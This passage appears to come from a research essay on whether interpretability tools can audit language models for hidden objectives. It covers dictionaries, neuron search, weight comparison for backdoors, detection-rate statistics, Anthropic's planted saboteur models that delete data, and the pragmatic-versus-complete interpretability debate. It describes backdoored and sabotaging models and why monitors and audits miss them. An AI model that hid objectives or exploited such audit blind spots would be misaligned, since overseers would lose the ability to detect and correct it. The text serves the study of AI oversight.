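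This reply is sound, but discovery needs testing too. Kantamneni and colleagues tried dictionaries on some discovery tasks, including finding misleading correlations and faulty labels in datasets. The dictionaries looked promising until simple methods achieved similar results. In the hidden-objective audit, the auditing agents didn't know which concept mattered. A dictionary should be most useful in that situation, but this one had no latent for the concept. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the researchers who ran the probing study, says it is reasonable to keep working on more ambitious versions of the method, as long as one doesn't think current dictionaries are already great.

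Auditors can also search with neurons, which requires neither labels nor a trained dictionary. Shone and Dunlap used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose relevant neurons. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They did this for models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a secret trigger appears, models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped to identify the neurons behind the planted behaviour. Some of the resulting audit methods start from the weights alone, which is useful for backdoors because an auditor who records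 activations would first have to guess the trigger. However, the comparison requires the original model and can reveal only what the retraining changed, so it would miss a problem that was already in the original.

### Presence and absence

An auditor who has found the faulty translations in the training data can be sure they are there, no matter how much of the activations the NLA failed to describe. But to claim that the model has no hidden objective, the auditor has to establish a limit on what the part the tools leave out can do, because the objective might be there.

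Average scores provide almost no such limit. Suppose a model does something harmful on one token in a million, and an explanation misses this so completely that it costs 5 nats on that token. The contribution to the average loss is

$$\frac{5}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.000005 \text{ nats}.$$

Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Gemma 2 9B raises the loss by 0.080 nats, which is 16,000 times the increase from omitting one behaviour that occurs once per million tokens. A dictionary with that score could be missing thousands of separate behaviours this rare, and a model that writes a billion tokens a day would still show each of them a thousand times a day.

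Measuring the rise in loss more precisely does not help much. If the rise varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, its average over five million tokens has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{5{,}000{,}000} = 0.0002$ nats, about 45 times the effect we are looking for. The substitution may also improve other predictions and so offset the damage.

The KL divergence avoids the second problem because it is never negative on any token. If its average were below 0.000005 nats, fewer than one token in a million could have a divergence of 5 nats or more. But even VPD, which trains directly on this quantity, raises the loss by at least 0.13 nats when the parts it labels as unimportant are left out. This limit on large divergences would also apply only to text like that in the test. A backdoor whose trigger never appears there adds nothing to the average, however large the divergence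 is when someone uses it. The max-of-K proofs cover every input, but only for a very small model.

A more practical approach is to measure how often an audit misses a planted problem. Take a detection rate of 13 percent, in the middle of the range that Noqta reports, and suppose that the agent never reports an objective that isn't there. If we start with a 10 percent suspicion that the model has such an objective, a positive report raises it to 100 percent. A negative report lowers it only to

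$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.87}{0.10 \times 0.87 + 0.90} = 8.8\%.$$

Ten negative reports would lower it to 2.7 percent if each run had an independent chance of success. But runs with the same tools share blind spots. If the NLA is at the wrong layer, the tenth run will miss the objective for the same reason as the first.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* asks how auditors can know they have caught everything. It proposes AI agents partly because they can play the same auditing game many times, whereas a human team knows the answer after its first attempt. In a later blind game, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data, to test whether its audits would expose them. Even catching all three would prove little, because an audit that catches only 37 percent of saboteurs has a 5 percent chance of doing so ($0.37^3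 \approx 0.05$).

Planted problems may also be easier to find than real ones. Anthropic didn't train its saboteurs to hide their sabotage or evade the audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a model that may be unable to put the trigger of its own backdoor into words, even though other techniques can detect it. An NLA could miss such a trigger. Also, if developers fix every problem their tools reveal, only the problems those tools miss remain, so a detection rate measured on planted problems becomes too optimistic.

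### How complete does interpretability have to be?

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, no longer expects the field to guarantee that something is absent from a model. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying in an interview that he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexities to give the robust guarantees that some people want. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarizes Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

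In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team proposes instead that researchers choose a problem that matters for safety and measure their progress on a proxy task, which has a measurable result and stands in for the real goal. They should start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. They can also pursue research out of curiosity, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the result. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda gives the example of Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simply adding a direction to the activations worked better than complex methods.

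The failed probes for harmful requests support testing on proxy tasks, because they showed that dictionaries with good reconstruction scores can still fail in practice. But proxy tasks are biased towards methods that find what researchers planted or labelled, because the tasks need a known answer. A method that could rule out unknown problems would get little credit for it.

Critics make this point more broadly. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that ignore a model's internals, so judging both by the same results favors whatever passes the test over understanding. It considers NLAs a failure on both counts, because their descriptions can include made-up thoughts of the kind an auditor wants to monitor, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for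 Interpretability* doubts that anyone can plan the most important breakthroughs around their uses, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them.

Some researchers still aim at complete understanding. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* lists Leo Gao (first author of the GPT-4 dictionary paper), Chris Olah, Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq in this programme, and estimates that it occupies the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers. Cammarata has become more optimistic about it because of evidence that neurons are readable. The best argument for the programme is that partial understanding can mislead people who rely on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Their warning is a good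 reason to want complete understanding, but it doesn't make complete understanding more achievable. Until someone achieves it, the warning also applies to every intermediate result of the programme.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which long pursued full understanding, has also shifted substantially over the past year toward research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team now works on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and on monitoring models for misalignment they don't express. Partial tools suit the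 first task because investigators already know that something went wrong and can check any explanation against the incident. Monitoring is more demanding, because the absence of an alarm is reassuring only if someone has measured how often the monitor misses misalignment.
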